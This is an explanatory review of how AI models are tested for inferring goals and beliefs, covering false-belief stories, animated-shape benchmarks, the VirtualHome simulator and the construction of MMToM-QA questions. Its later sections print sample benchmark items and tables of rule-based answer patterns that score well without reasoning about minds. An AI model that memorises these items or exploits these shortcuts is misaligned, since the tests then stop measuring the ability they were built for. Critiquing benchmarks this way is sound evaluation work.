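# Testing whether AI models infer goals and beliefs from simulated household videos

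## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour: ideas and tests before 2024

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI models for part of this ability with videos of a simulated character searching an apartment for an object. For example, a woman might come into a kitchen, walk past a wine glass on the table without taking it, and go to a closed cupboard. The model has to infer what she wants and what she thinks is in the cupboard.

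Most people would say that she doesn't want the wine glass, since she could have picked it up, and that she expects to find something else in the cupboard. The scene simplifies an example in *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), where the alternative to the wine glass is a cupcake. In these tests, a goal is usually the object a character is trying to get, and a belief is what the character takes to be true of the world, usually where an object is. If the cupboard turns out to hold only plates, the woman acted on a false belief, one that differs from the true state of the kitchen.

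### The false-belief test

Psychologists have used that gap between belief and fact for decades. The OECS encyclopedia article on theory of mind traces the modern research to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, a question that child psychologists then took up. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look when he came back. They were three to nine years old, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. To answer correctly, a child has to ignore where she knows the chocolate is and name the cupboard where Maxi left it. Children can do this from about the age of four, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large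 Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

A test of belief inference shows little unless the belief is false. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, point out that an observer can often predict what someone will do just by looking at the world. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is searching for food, an observer can reasonably guess that she'll look in the basket without thinking about her mind. Predicting from the facts and predicting from her beliefs give different answers only when her beliefs are false.

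In one later version of the test, the Sally-Anne test, Sally hides a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box without Sally seeing. In another, the unexpected-contents test, a child sees that a crayon box holds sweets and has to say what someone who has seen only the outside will think is in it.

### Working backwards from an action

In these stories the child hears what happened and predicts an action. The kitchen scene requires the opposite inference, from an action to the goal and belief behind it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed an account of how people do this. In planning, a person uses a goal and a belief to choose an action. For example, someone who wants a cupcake and thinks there is one in the cupboard goes to the cupboard. Inverse planning means working out which goal and belief would make the observed action most likely.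 It assumes that people are rational, in the sense that they plan more or less sensibly towards their goals given what they believe.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose the woman wants either the wine glass or a cupcake, and that she either does or does not think there is a cupcake in the cupboard. Before she moves, the four combinations are equally likely. Now imagine 400 such women, 100 for each combination, and estimate how many would walk past the table and go to the cupboard. (The figures are invented.)

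| What she wants | Does she think a cupcake is in the cupboard? | Women out of 100 who go to the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Cupcake | Yes | 90 |
| Cupcake | No | 10 |
| Wine glass | Yes | 10 |
| Wine glass | No | 10 |

The tens allow for women who overlook the glass or who open a cupboard without expecting to find much. In all, 120 women go to the cupboard, and 100 of them want a cupcake. An observer who sees a woman walk to the cupboard should therefore raise the probability that she wants a cupcake from 50% to about 83%.

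That figure applies only when the observer doesn't know what she believes. If the observer learns that she thinks there is no cupcake in the cupboard, only the two "No" rows remain, with ten women in each, so the probability drops back to 50% and the walk gives no information about her goal. If she thinks there is a cupcake inside, the probability is 90%. Inferences about her belief depend on her goal in the same way. If she is known to want a cupcake, the walk makes it 90% likely that she thinks one is in the cupboard, but if she is known to want the wine glass, that probability stays at 50%. Inferring either a goal or a belief from an action therefore requires an assumption about the other. The method can handle false beliefs because the calculation doesn't use the cupcake's real location.

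Baker and other co-workers published a fuller version of the theory in 2017, which covers beliefs, desires and what a person can perceive. Its evidence came from simple settings, with fewer than 100 sample scenes in each study. Those were enough to compare the theory with people's judgements, but far too few to train or test a learning system.

### Written stories

The first tests for machines used false-belief stories. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) built a set of these stories and found that every neural network they tried failed on it, and did worse when they added random sentences to the text. A year later Le, Boureau and Nickel released ToMi, a better balanced set that includes distracting sentences. A program assembles each story from templates in which people enter and leave rooms and someone moves an object. The questions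 cover where the object is, where it was at the start, where one character will look for it, and where one character thinks another will look. No question concerns what a character wants. The language is stilted, and it is sometimes unclear who saw what.

Researchers then began testing large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, handled false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-old children, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in such models without anyone building it in. Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed a detail or two in Kosinski's stories.

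In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she cannot see into. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 99%. The model still gave "chocolate" 95% when Ullman made the bag transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believes had told her about the popcorn beforehand, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a second story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

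Ullman uses an analogy to defend relying on a handful of hand-made stories. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplying, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned the method. The argument has some force, but the failures were less uniform than the list suggests. In the transparent-bag story, a differently worded prompt about what Sam loves eating did produce "popcorn". Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, and traced the difference to a stray double space in the prompt. An answer that depends on a double space is not much evidence of understanding, but this sensitivity also makes single failures harder to interpret.

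In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often miss the common-sense fact that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is more a gap in knowledge about seeing than in reasoning about minds. It would not explain the answer about Mark, whose story has no transparent container.

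These findings about particular models are now out of date. GPT-4, released the next month, reached human level on standard false-belief tasks, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The same review warns that these tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data and that large models did not always succeed on reworded versions. The concern about memorised stories continued after GPT-3.5 and is one reason later researchers preferred to generate new material by program.

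### BigToM, zero-shot testing and chance level

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, did so for stories. They drew up a template of causes and effects (what a person wants, sees, believes and does) and had GPT-4 write one sentence for each slot. They then recombined the sentences of 200 filled templates in 25 ways to make the 5,000 items of BigToM. In one story a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Two versions of the story differ only in whether Noor sees the swap. A model earned credit for the false-belief version only if it also got the true-belief version right, since it might otherwise have passed by overlooking the swap.

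Some of the items, like the kitchen scene, require inferring a belief from behaviour. In another, Mei, a pearl diver, has picked out an oyster. An octopus opens it, there is no pearl, and the octopus swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, so presumably she believes it contains a pearl. GPT-4 did much worse on such items than on the others. When inferring a belief from what the person saw, it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right in 97% of cases, as long as the story did not state the person's initial belief. When inferring a belief from an action, it got both right in 40%. People also found this direction hard, scoring 82% on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief one. Gandhi and colleagues attributed this to real uncertainty about whether the character had noticed the change.

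Scores like these should be compared with chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 33% with three. BigToM questions have two options, so a guesser would get both versions of a story right about 25% of the time, and GPT-4's 40% is a little above that. Most of the other models scored far below 50% on the backward items, so they systematically picked the wrong belief. The answer format can also lower a score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied models built to reason at length before answering, and found that two of them did dramatically better on one set of stories without the answer options.

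The other idea is zero-shot testing, in which a model gets no example questions with answers before the test. On BigToM items that ask what a person will do next, GPT-4 got both versions right 79% of the time zero-shot and 98% after one solved example (again without a stated initial belief). The human participants had also seen an example, so Gandhi and colleagues considered the one-example comparison fairer. But they warned that a model shown a worked chain of reasoning could solve most items by copying its pattern. Zero-shot testing avoids that problem, but it sometimes penalises a model that has merely misunderstood the task.

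In BigToM's main conditions, the story states what the person wants, so a model never has to infer a goal. Each story is also only a few sentences long, so the facts that matter have already been picked out for the model.

### Simple animations

Other researchers had models watch behaviour, borrowing from experiments with infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. For *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) generated 8,400 short 3D animations in which a cone, cube or sphere moves among walls, ramps and gaps to reach an object. A model first watches how the shape usually behaves, then rates how surprising a new video is. It scores a point when it rates a video of out-of-character behaviour as more surprising than a matched video of in-character behaviour. The tests cover which object the shape prefers, whether it takes an efficient path, whether a hidden obstacle would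 explain a detour, and how much effort the shape will make to reach each object.

Individual people ordered 91% of the pairs correctly, compared with 96% for an inverse-planning program and 90% for a neural network. When Shu and colleagues kept one type of trial out of the training data and tested on it, the program scored 94% and the network 65%. Both had received the exact positions of everything in the scene, however, so these scores are little evidence of how well they would understand video.

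*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) used videos of flat shapes in a grid seen from above, again in pairs with a chance level of 50%. After training on thousands of background scenes, its neural networks were nearly perfect at predicting that a shape would take the short way round an obstacle. They scored between 26% and 48% on whether a shape has a favourite object. Two of the three networks had mostly learned to predict that the shape would move to the closer object.

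*PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) added a second character. It contains 500 animations of two shapes that help, hinder or ignore each other. One task was to identify each shape's goal and the relationship between the two, and the other was to predict their movements over the next five seconds. People named the goal correctly 97% of the time and an inverse-planning program 87%, while two neural networks stayed below 50%. Chance was far below 50% because there were so many possible goals. The shapes had a limited field of view, and the simulation tracked what each one believed about the scene, but neither task included identifying those beliefs.

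AGENT and BIB also deliberately leave out false beliefs, because children understand goals as infants, before they can pass false-belief tests. The BIB paper calls a test of perceptions and beliefs a natural extension of the work.

### What was missing by the end of 2023

The woman in the kitchen fits neither kind of test. A story would have to mention the wine glass, so the reader would know that it matters. In a video, the glass is one of dozens of things in the room, and the viewer has to notice that she could see it and walked on. An animation can also show a character passing an object in view, but when a cone heads for a cube, viewers can make little use of what they know about cupboards and what people keep in them. Someone searching an apartment may also perform dozens of actions, and a cupboard she passed early on without opening can bear on what she believes several minutes later.

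Videos of real people would be realistic, but somebody would have to record what each person wanted and believed at every moment to provide the correct answers. Netanyahu and colleagues gave this difficulty as a reason for simulating their shapes. Jin and colleagues also objected that existing tests used either video or text, whereas people use both to work out what someone is trying to do. A household simulator could meet these objections by producing long, realistic activity in both video and text, with a reliable record of the character's goal and beliefs throughout.

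## The household simulator and what it records, 2018 to early 2024

The simulator used in these tests began as a way to give robots instructions. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, noted that people leave out steps when they describe a chore. A person told to "switch on the television and watch it from the sofa" knows to sit down first, but a robot needs every step. The researchers asked online workers to describe household activities and then rewrite the descriptions as programs, which are lists of simple actions on particular objects. The program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on it and watch the television. Each object has a number, which shows that the television in the last step is the same one as in the first.

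The workers produced 2,821 usable programs, with an average of 11.6 steps. To animate the programs, the team furnished six homes in Unity, a video game engine, with about 357 objects in each. They animated only the 12 most common actions, such as walking, grabbing, opening and closing, so most of the workers' programs could not run. They then generated another 5,193 programs that used only those 12 actions, and played each one in a randomly chosen home, varying the character, the cameras and the positions of some objects. In the animations, one character used the toilet fully clothed, and objects sometimes sank into the body of the character carrying them.

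Because VirtualHome rendered every frame, it could also save exactly what was in it. It recorded when each action happened, the character's pose, which pixels belonged to which object and how far away everything was. It recorded no beliefs, because its characters had none. The software looked up the location of each object in a character's program and sent the character straight there. A character programmed to fetch milk would walk directly to it, so her behaviour could never show a mistaken belief about where it was.

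### Characters that have to search

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) added characters that have to look for things. It tested whether an AI helper, Bob, could watch another character, Alice, do a chore once, work out her goal, and then help her reach the same goal in a different apartment. The extended simulator, VirtualHome-Social, has seven apartments and lets several characters act at once, one of which a person can control.

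Alice's goal is a list of conditions, for example that two plates and one wine glass are on the dinner table. Any two plates will do. A planning program chooses her actions as she goes. She knows which objects exist in the apartment but not where they are.

Bob recognised goals with a neural network trained on thousands of Alice's demonstrations. The network received the exact state of every visible object rather than video. On new combinations of familiar conditions, 85% of the conditions it named were right, and it found 96% of the conditions in Alice's goals. When it received her actions instead of object states, both figures rose to 99%, compared with less than 10% by chance. When a goal mixed two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, the network given object states fell to 68% and 64% on the same two measures. These demonstrations were easier to interpret than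 an unfinished search, because Alice always succeeded and the record included her putting each object where she wanted it.

### One episode, step by step

In January 2024 Jin and colleagues used the same planner to make the videos for MMToM-QA. At the start of each episode, one simulated run of a character in an apartment, a program picks the apartment, a goal and an initial state, which fixes where the character and all the objects are. The apartments have on average about 26 objects and 16 containers and surfaces.

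The simulator stores the character's belief about each object as a probability for each place it might be. Before she has seen anything, every place has the same probability. At each step she sees everything in the room she is in, except what is inside closed containers. The program updates her belief, plans her next action and carries it out, repeating this until she reaches her goal. The simulator then renders the completed sequence of actions as video.

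The general theory of such problems is much older than the simulator. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a partially observable Markov decision process by six components:

- the possible states of the world, here every possible arrangement of the apartment;
- the possible actions, such as walking, opening and grabbing;
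- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability that an action turns one state into another;
- a reward function, which gives the value of taking an action in a state, and so represents the goal;
- the possible observations;
- an observation function *O*, which gives the probability of each observation after an action and the state it leads to.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the character receives observations but never the full state. Her task is to collect as much reward as she can over time. She must choose actions using her belief, which in this theory is a probability for every possible state. If she calculates it correctly, her belief contains all the information from her past that is relevant to the current state, so she needs no other memory.

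When she takes action *a* and observes *o*, her new probability for a state *s′* is

*b′(s′)* = *O(s′, a, o)* × Σ *T(s, a, s′) b(s)* ÷ *P(o | a, b)*

The sum covers all the states *s* she might previously have been in, and gives the probability that she is now in *s′* before she takes the observation into account. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to states in which she would be likely to see what she saw. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

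Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants a cupcake, which could be in any of four closed containers. She opens the fridge and finds it empty. Opening the fridge doesn't move the cupcake, so the sum for each container equals the probability she gave it before.

| Where the cupcake might be | Belief before | Probability of an empty fridge if it is there | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
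| Fridge | 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Microwave | 25% | 1 | 25% | 33.3% |
| Oven | 25% | 1 | 25% | 33.3% |
| Cupboard | 25% | 1 | 25% | 33.3% |

The products add up to 75%, which was her probability of finding the fridge empty, and dividing each by 75% gives the last column. If she then opens the oven and finds no cupcake there either, the microwave and the cupboard get 50% each. The same calculation works when the starting probabilities are unequal. If she had begun with 40% for the fridge, 30% for the microwave, 20% for the oven and 10% for the cupboard, finding the fridge empty would have raised the other three to 50%, 33% and 17%.

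One look is enough to rule out the fridge because, in this example, actions always work and she always sees correctly. Jin and colleagues make the same assumptions about their characters. The theory also covers cases where actions or observations are less reliable. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, with its goal in the third. Its moves go the wrong way 10% of the time, and it is equally likely to start in any of the other three squares. If it tries to go east twice and sees no goal either time, it should give the easternmost square a probability of 74%, but it can't rule out the westernmost, which still has a probability of 10%.

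The household planner draws one complete arrangement of the apartment at random, according to the character's probabilities, and plans as if that arrangement were real, rather than weighing all the possibilities at once. After the woman finds the fridge empty, it might draw an arrangement with the cupcake in the oven, and she would walk to the oven. If the cupcake is in fact in the microwave, she is acting on a false guess, although her stored probability for the oven is only 33%. A statement such as "she thinks there is a cupcake in the oven" therefore simplifies what the simulator stores. The program keeps a guess until she sees something that contradicts it, so she doesn't change her mind at every step.

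Given the guess, the planner works at two levels. It first tries out possible orders for meeting the goal's conditions with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences and favours the promising ones. It then works backwards from the first condition until it reaches an action that the character can do now. She carries out that action and looks again, and the planner starts over, which takes about 0.05 seconds. Puig and colleagues also added a rule that makes characters close a container if they find nothing useful in it, because people tend to do that at home. Closing a cupboard without taking anything therefore suggests to a viewer that the character wanted nothing in it.

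### What the simulator saves

For each episode, Jin and colleagues save the colour frames, depth frames that give the distance to each point in the picture, masks that show which pixels belong to which object, the character's 3D body poses, and camera data. They also save scene graphs, which list the objects and their states, with links for relations such as "the cupcake is inside the microwave". The record also includes the character's actions, beliefs and goal, and a second program uses it to write the questions.

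With enough work, people could produce most of this for films of real homes by tracing the objects, naming the actions and noting what is in each cupboard, although Jin and colleagues mention the cost and the loss of privacy. But no camera records a person's beliefs or goal. An annotator who watches a woman open a cupboard and writes "thinks the cupcake is in there" has made the same inference that the test is supposed to check. Asking the woman during the search would help, but the interruptions could change how she searches. In the simulator, nobody has to infer the goal or beliefs, because the actions were generated from a stored goal and stored probabilities.

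Jin and colleagues made a further 40 videos by having three people steer the character towards assigned goals in two new apartments. Each person's goal is known because the researchers set it. The simulator can also compute what each person had a chance to see, but it doesn't directly record what they believed as a result.

### Do the characters behave like people?

Exact records of a character's mind are of limited use if she doesn't behave like a person, so Puig and colleagues tested in 2020 whether viewers found the behavior humanlike. Six people steered Alice through 30 chores by clicking on objects and choosing actions from a menu, with the same limited view that the planner had. Eight other people then watched 15 videos each, some showing a character steered by a person and others a character controlled by the planner. The viewers knew the goal and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed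 that the character behaved like a human with that goal in that apartment. They were told to judge the choice of actions and ignore the animation quality.

Characters steered by people scored 3.72 on average, and those steered by the planner scored 3.38. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and Puig and colleagues concluded that the planner produces plans similar to those of people. People also finished the chores in slightly fewer steps, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

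With eight raters, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap in ratings from about 0.2 points in the planner's favour to almost 0.9 points in people's favour, which would be large on a five-point scale. When Jin and colleagues later described the planner as verified to produce human-like plans, they claimed more than this check supports. The raters also knew the goal in advance, so their ratings don't show whether a viewer could have worked it out from the behaviour, and nobody asked them what the character believed.

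According to their comments, though, people avoided looking in unlikely places and going back and forth between rooms, while the planned character sometimes searched in an odd order. Puig and colleagues attribute this to the planner's limited search and its random draws. The character's starting belief probably contributes too, since it gives every place equal probability and ignores where people usually keep cupcakes. In a test of mind-reading, a viewer who applies ordinary knowledge of kitchens may therefore misread the character.

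Planned characters also handled conflict worse than characters played by people. In one trial, Bob wrongly tried to put a wine glass in the dishwasher while Alice wanted it on the table. The planned Alice got stuck in a loop with Bob, each undoing the other's move. A person playing Alice dealt with the other objects first and returned to the glass at the end. Over 30 chores with a helper that misunderstood the goal, results were significantly better when a person played Alice (p = 0.03). This is some reason for caution about later videos with two simulated characters. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), still lists a lack of authentic data as a weakness of tests such as MuMA-ToM, a two-character test from August 2024.

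### Videos made from scripts

VirtualHome characters can also follow a script written in advance. *BDIQA* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, February 2024) contains 3,527 videos made this way, with 19,932 questions and answers. The name refers to belief, desire and intention. Each video shows two characters, Alice and Job. Alice's desire is one of 10 household activities, such as having a meal. Her intentions are the steps towards it, drawn from 28 kinds of sub-task, such as fetching food. Mao and colleagues wrote 12 story templates for each activity.

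The labels come from the script. If Alice is scripted to have a meal, having a meal is her desire. For beliefs, a program tracks the objects and characters and applies the rule of the Sally-Anne test. In one story, Job takes the only food out of the fridge while Alice is in the living room. She then walks to the empty fridge, and the program labels her as believing the food is in it.

In an episode made with the planner, the character goes to the fridge because of the probabilities in her stored belief. Alice goes there because her actions are scripted, and the rule assigns her belief separately, so her action and belief match only as far as the scriptwriter made them match. However, scripts let researchers decide exactly when a false belief arises and make sure that it concerns something that matters in the story.

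The five kinds of question concern what Alice wants to do, what a character does after a given step, where a character thinks an object is, where the object really is, and whether a character has a true or a false belief about it. The second kind is meant to test intention, but a viewer who recognises the next action can answer it without thinking about what anyone wants. At the easier of two difficulty levels, Alice gets what she wants, follows a simple plan and has true beliefs. At the harder level, Job may stop her from getting what she wants, her steps are more varied and beliefs may be false.

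Mao and colleagues tested video question-answering models that predate current multimodal models, so the results are now of historical interest. Without training on BDIQA, the best of three models answered 13.6% of the belief, desire and intention questions correctly, and the other two about 1% or less. Picking at random from the dataset's 58 possible answers would give about 2%. Training on a tenth of the training questions brought the best score to 32%. After training on all of them, Comem, a 2018 model, reached 79%, compared with 84% for people.

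The trained models' high scores are not good evidence that they could infer beliefs. To say where Alice thinks the food is, a viewer normally has to know where it was and whether she saw it move. Yet Comem did better on belief questions than on questions about where objects really were, by 81% to 74% at the easier level and 76% to 67% at the harder one. Mao and colleagues suggest that some answers may be more common for certain kinds of question, or that the models may not reason in the expected way. They also think the gap between Comem and people may be small because the questions and answers have limited variety. A model trained on thousands of solved questions from 120 templates can learn which answers usually go with which scenes, and may have little need to work out what Alice saw.

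## Turning an episode into a question: MMToM-QA, January 2024

To turn simulated searches into a test, researchers have to pick moments in them and write questions whose answers they can defend. Jin and colleagues did this for MMToM-QA, released in January 2024 and presented that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The test has 600 questions about 134 videos, which average 1,462 frames and 36 actions each. For each question, a model receives a video and a written description of the search up to a certain moment, then chooses which of two statements about what the character wants or believes is more likely to be true.

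Half of the questions are about beliefs, in three types of 100 questions each, and half are about goals, in four types of 75 each. Jin and colleagues also provide 1,000 videos with full records but no questions. Developers can use these to teach a model how characters search, and the test is still zero-shot. Another 120 questions, made by the same method, come from the 40 videos in which people steered the character. The original set is still in use in *Who Knows What* (October 2026), which has the same seven question types in the same numbers.

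### Three types of belief question

Every belief question includes a hypothetical goal, such as "If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine". The model then chooses between the statement that Elizabeth thinks there is a bottle of wine in a certain container and the statement that she thinks there isn't.

In type 1.1, true belief, the character is about to open a container that holds the object. For example, Elizabeth has opened and closed the oven and all four kitchen cabinets, and is now walking to the fridge to open it. There is wine in the fridge. The right answer is that she thinks there is wine in it, because a person who wants wine has little reason to open a fridge that she thinks has none.

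Type 1.2, false belief, is the same except that the object isn't there. Jennifer is about to open a living-room cabinet that contains a plate, a bag of chips and four other things, but no cupcake. If she wants a cupcake, the right answer is that she thinks there is one in the cabinet. A model that doesn't distinguish what is in the cabinet from what Jennifer thinks is in it will get this question wrong, although it would have answered the one about Elizabeth correctly.

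Type 1.3, belief tracking, concerns a container that the character has ignored. Charles passes the fridge, opens and closes two kitchen cabinets without finding what he wants, and walks on to the dishwasher. If he wants a salmon, the right answer is that he thinks there isn't one in the fridge, since he passed the fridge and hasn't gone back. The model has to consider the whole search because the latest action doesn't involve the fridge.

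The "if" in these questions introduces an assumption, and the character may not actually want the object. In one of the released episodes, Thomas is about to open a fridge that contains a cupcake. The question's premise is that he wants a cupcake, and the right answer is that he thinks there is one in the fridge. By the next question, he has opened the fridge, left the cupcake there and moved on to the microwave, and the premise is now that he wants a condiment bottle.

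### Four types of goal question

In a goal question, both statements name an object that the character may have been trying to get.

In type 2.1 (goal given true belief), the character walks towards a container that holds one of the two objects, and has already seen the other without taking it. For example, James has looked in the stove, the fridge and the microwave, and is now approaching a living-room cabinet. Does he want a bottle of wine or an apple? The cabinet contains both, so his direction doesn't show which he wants. But he left two apples in the fridge, so he probably wants the wine.

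In type 2.2, goal given false belief, the question includes a belief. In one example, Mark walks towards the seventh kitchen cabinet, which contains a water glass. The model has to suppose that Mark thinks there is no water glass inside, and then choose whether his goal is a water glass or a cupcake. The right answer is the cupcake.

The invented figures from the earlier kitchen example show how much the supposition matters. There, 90% of people who expect to find what they want in a cupboard go to it, and 10% of people who don't expect to find it there go anyway. Suppose 100 people want a water glass and 100 want a cupcake, and half of each group expect to find it in the seventh cabinet. Then 50 people from each group would go there, so an observer couldn't infer from the walk which item someone wanted. If instead none of those who want a glass expect to find one there, only 10 of them go,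 while 50 of the cupcake group still do. The probability that someone walking to the cabinet wants a cupcake rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%.

Type 2.3, goal given updated belief, ends a moment later in the search. Mary opens six containers in the kitchen. The last is a cabinet that holds a bag of chips, and she closes it without taking anything. The answer options are the chips and a condiment bottle. She could have wanted either while she was walking to the cabinet, but after she closes it the condiment bottle is the better answer, because she would have taken the chips if she had wanted them.

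Type 2.4, goal given future actions, is meant to be different. In the example, William opens and closes the first kitchen cabinet, then walks towards the fifth, which contains only an apple. The options are a wine glass and a dish bowl, and the second is correct. Jin and colleagues explain that William is walking towards the right side of the room, where he might later reach a dish bowl in the dishwasher. A model would therefore need to know where things are and which way he is going.

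In this example, at least, a model can use the full description of William's apartment to answer correctly in an easier way, without predicting where he will go. The first cabinet, which he has just closed, contains a wine glass, so he has already passed one up, just as James passed up the apples. The dishwasher contains both a wine glass and a dish bowl, so his direction doesn't favour either answer.

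### Why the questions tie goals to beliefs

Many earlier tests asked about a belief or a goal separately, but Jin and colleagues wanted models to infer the two together. The belief questions specify the goal because, without the mention of wine, Elizabeth's walk to the fridge could mean she expected to find a salmon or an apple there. Type 2.2 questions specify part of the belief and leave the goal to be inferred.

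In types 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, the question states neither the character's goal nor their beliefs. The model has to assume something about those beliefs, for example that James thinks the cabinet might contain what he wants. Both answer options are about goals, though, so the model never has to state this assumption.

### How a program finds the right and wrong options

The program that writes the questions needs one statement that fits the character's behaviour and one that doesn't. It finds them with what Jin and colleagues call an ideal observer, a program that starts with every possible combination of a goal and a belief and removes those the episode rules out.

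At each step, the observer receives exactly what the character could see. It first removes beliefs that contradict this. If Mary has looked into an empty cabinet, she can't still think there is a plate in it. The observer also has the planner that controls the character. For each remaining combination of goal and belief, it runs the planner to predict what the character would do, and compares the prediction with what the character did.

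Jin and colleagues write that they eliminate a combination when its simulated actions are "consistent" with the real ones. This appears to be a slip for "inconsistent", because otherwise the program would discard every combination that fitted the behaviour and keep those that didn't.

In Mary's episode, for example, the apartment contains 11 kinds of object. She starts in the living room, where there is a book on the sofa, and walks into the kitchen, where an apple, a bottle of wine, a plate and a water glass are on the table. By the time she closes the last cabinet, she has also seen the chips. If she had wanted any of these six things, the planner would have made her take it, so none of them is her goal. The other five are still possible.

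| Seen and not taken | Not yet seen |
|---|---|
| Book | Condiment bottle |
| Apple | Salmon |
| Bottle of wine | Cupcake |
| Plate | Wine glass |
| Water glass | Dish bowl |
| Bag of chips | |

For a type 2.3 question, the wrong option must be something in the container that Mary has just closed, which leaves only the chips. The right option can be anything in the second column, and the program chose the condiment bottle. When several questions are possible at the same moment, the program picks one at random. It later discards some questions to balance the types.

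The ideal observer has the character's exact field of view and the program that decides her actions, so it can rule out the chips completely. A viewer has neither and can only judge the chips unlikely, since a real person might close the cabinet and come back for them later. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the options as neither surely true nor surely false. They also tested 120 of the questions on people, and most participants chose the official answer to each one.

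The official answers to belief questions, however, are not simply read from the simulator's stored belief. In a different released episode, another character called Mark is searching a kitchen with a salmon in the microwave. Two consecutive questions suppose that he wants a salmon. In the first, he has just closed the first kitchen cabinet, and the right answer is that he thinks the salmon is *not* in the microwave. In the second, he has closed the same cabinet and is about to open the microwave, and the right answer is that he thinks the salmon *is* in it.

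Mark saw nothing new in between, so his stored probability for the microwave can't have changed. A viewer can reasonably give both answers, because Mark's turn towards the microwave is new evidence about what he thinks. But if he did want a salmon, the earlier answer was probably wrong about him. A character who starts by giving every place the same probability never concludes that an unopened microwave is empty. At most, he thinks the salmon is just as likely to be in the fridge. The right answers to questions like these are therefore the best explanation of the behaviour so far, which may differ from what the simulator recorded. This is reasonable to test, but it gives up some of the advantage of having an exact record of the character's mind.

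### What the written description contains

A program then turns the record into text with simple templates. The text is accurate but clumsy, with phrases such as "walktowards stove" and "2 dishbowls are inside the 4th kitchencabinet from left to right". Jin and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 with one or two examples of good rewriting and told the model to improve the language without changing the meaning.

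The finished description has two parts. The first lists the furniture in each room of the apartment and the contents of every container, including those nobody has opened. In Mary's case, it includes the condiment bottle in the microwave, which she hasn't seen. The second lists her actions from the start of the episode, for example that she "walks towards the first kitchen cabinet, opens it, and then closes it".

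A reader therefore knows more than Mary does and can recognise when she has a false belief. But the description leaves out what she can see at each moment, what she walks past and how the furniture is arranged. In Charles's case, a reader can tell from the text that he hasn't opened the fridge, but only the video shows that he walked past it and could have opened it.

GPT-4 did not always preserve the meaning. Three of the released questions come from the same episode, in which Elizabeth looks for wine, and all three describe the apartment as it was at the start. In one description, a remote control is in the living-room cabinet; in another, it is on the coffee table in the same room; and the third doesn't mention a remote control in the living room. At most one of these can be right. The mistake doesn't affect a question about wine, but a similar mistake about where the wine is would.

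### Answering by rule

The definitions of the seven question types also determine much about the answers. In every question of types 1.1 and 1.2, the character is about to open the container, so the right answer is that she thinks the object is inside. In every type 1.3 question, she has ignored the container, so the right answer is that she thinks the object isn't there. The goal questions follow patterns too.

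| Type | Questions | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 100 | She thinks the object is in the container |
| 1.2 False belief | 100 | She thinks the object is in the container |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | 100 | She thinks the object isn't in the container |
| 2.1 Goal given true belief | 75 | The object that she hasn't seen yet |
| 2.2 Goal given false belief | 75 | The object that the supposition doesn't mention |
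| 2.3 Goal given updated belief | 75 | The object that wasn't in the container she just closed |
| 2.4 Goal given future actions | 75 | An object that she hasn't seen yet, some distance away |

These patterns are deduced from the definitions. Jin and colleagues don't discuss them, but the questions available for checking fit them. For 14 of the released belief questions, from seven episodes, the answer is "inside" in the 11 where the character is about to open the container and "not inside" in the other three. The seven examples that Jin and colleagues print in full also fit. The checked questions are only a small part of the 600, so the rest could include exceptions.

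If there are none, a program with no knowledge of minds could get an expected score of 65% from the question and the two options alone, without the video or description. It would always choose "inside" for belief questions, which is right in 200 cases out of 300. For type 2.2, it would choose whichever object isn't in the supposition, which is right every time. It would guess on the other 225 questions.

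| What the program uses | Belief questions right (of 300) | Goal questions right (of 300) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| The question and options | 200 | 187.5 | 65% |
| Also the last action, and what is in a container just closed | 300 | 225 | 88% |
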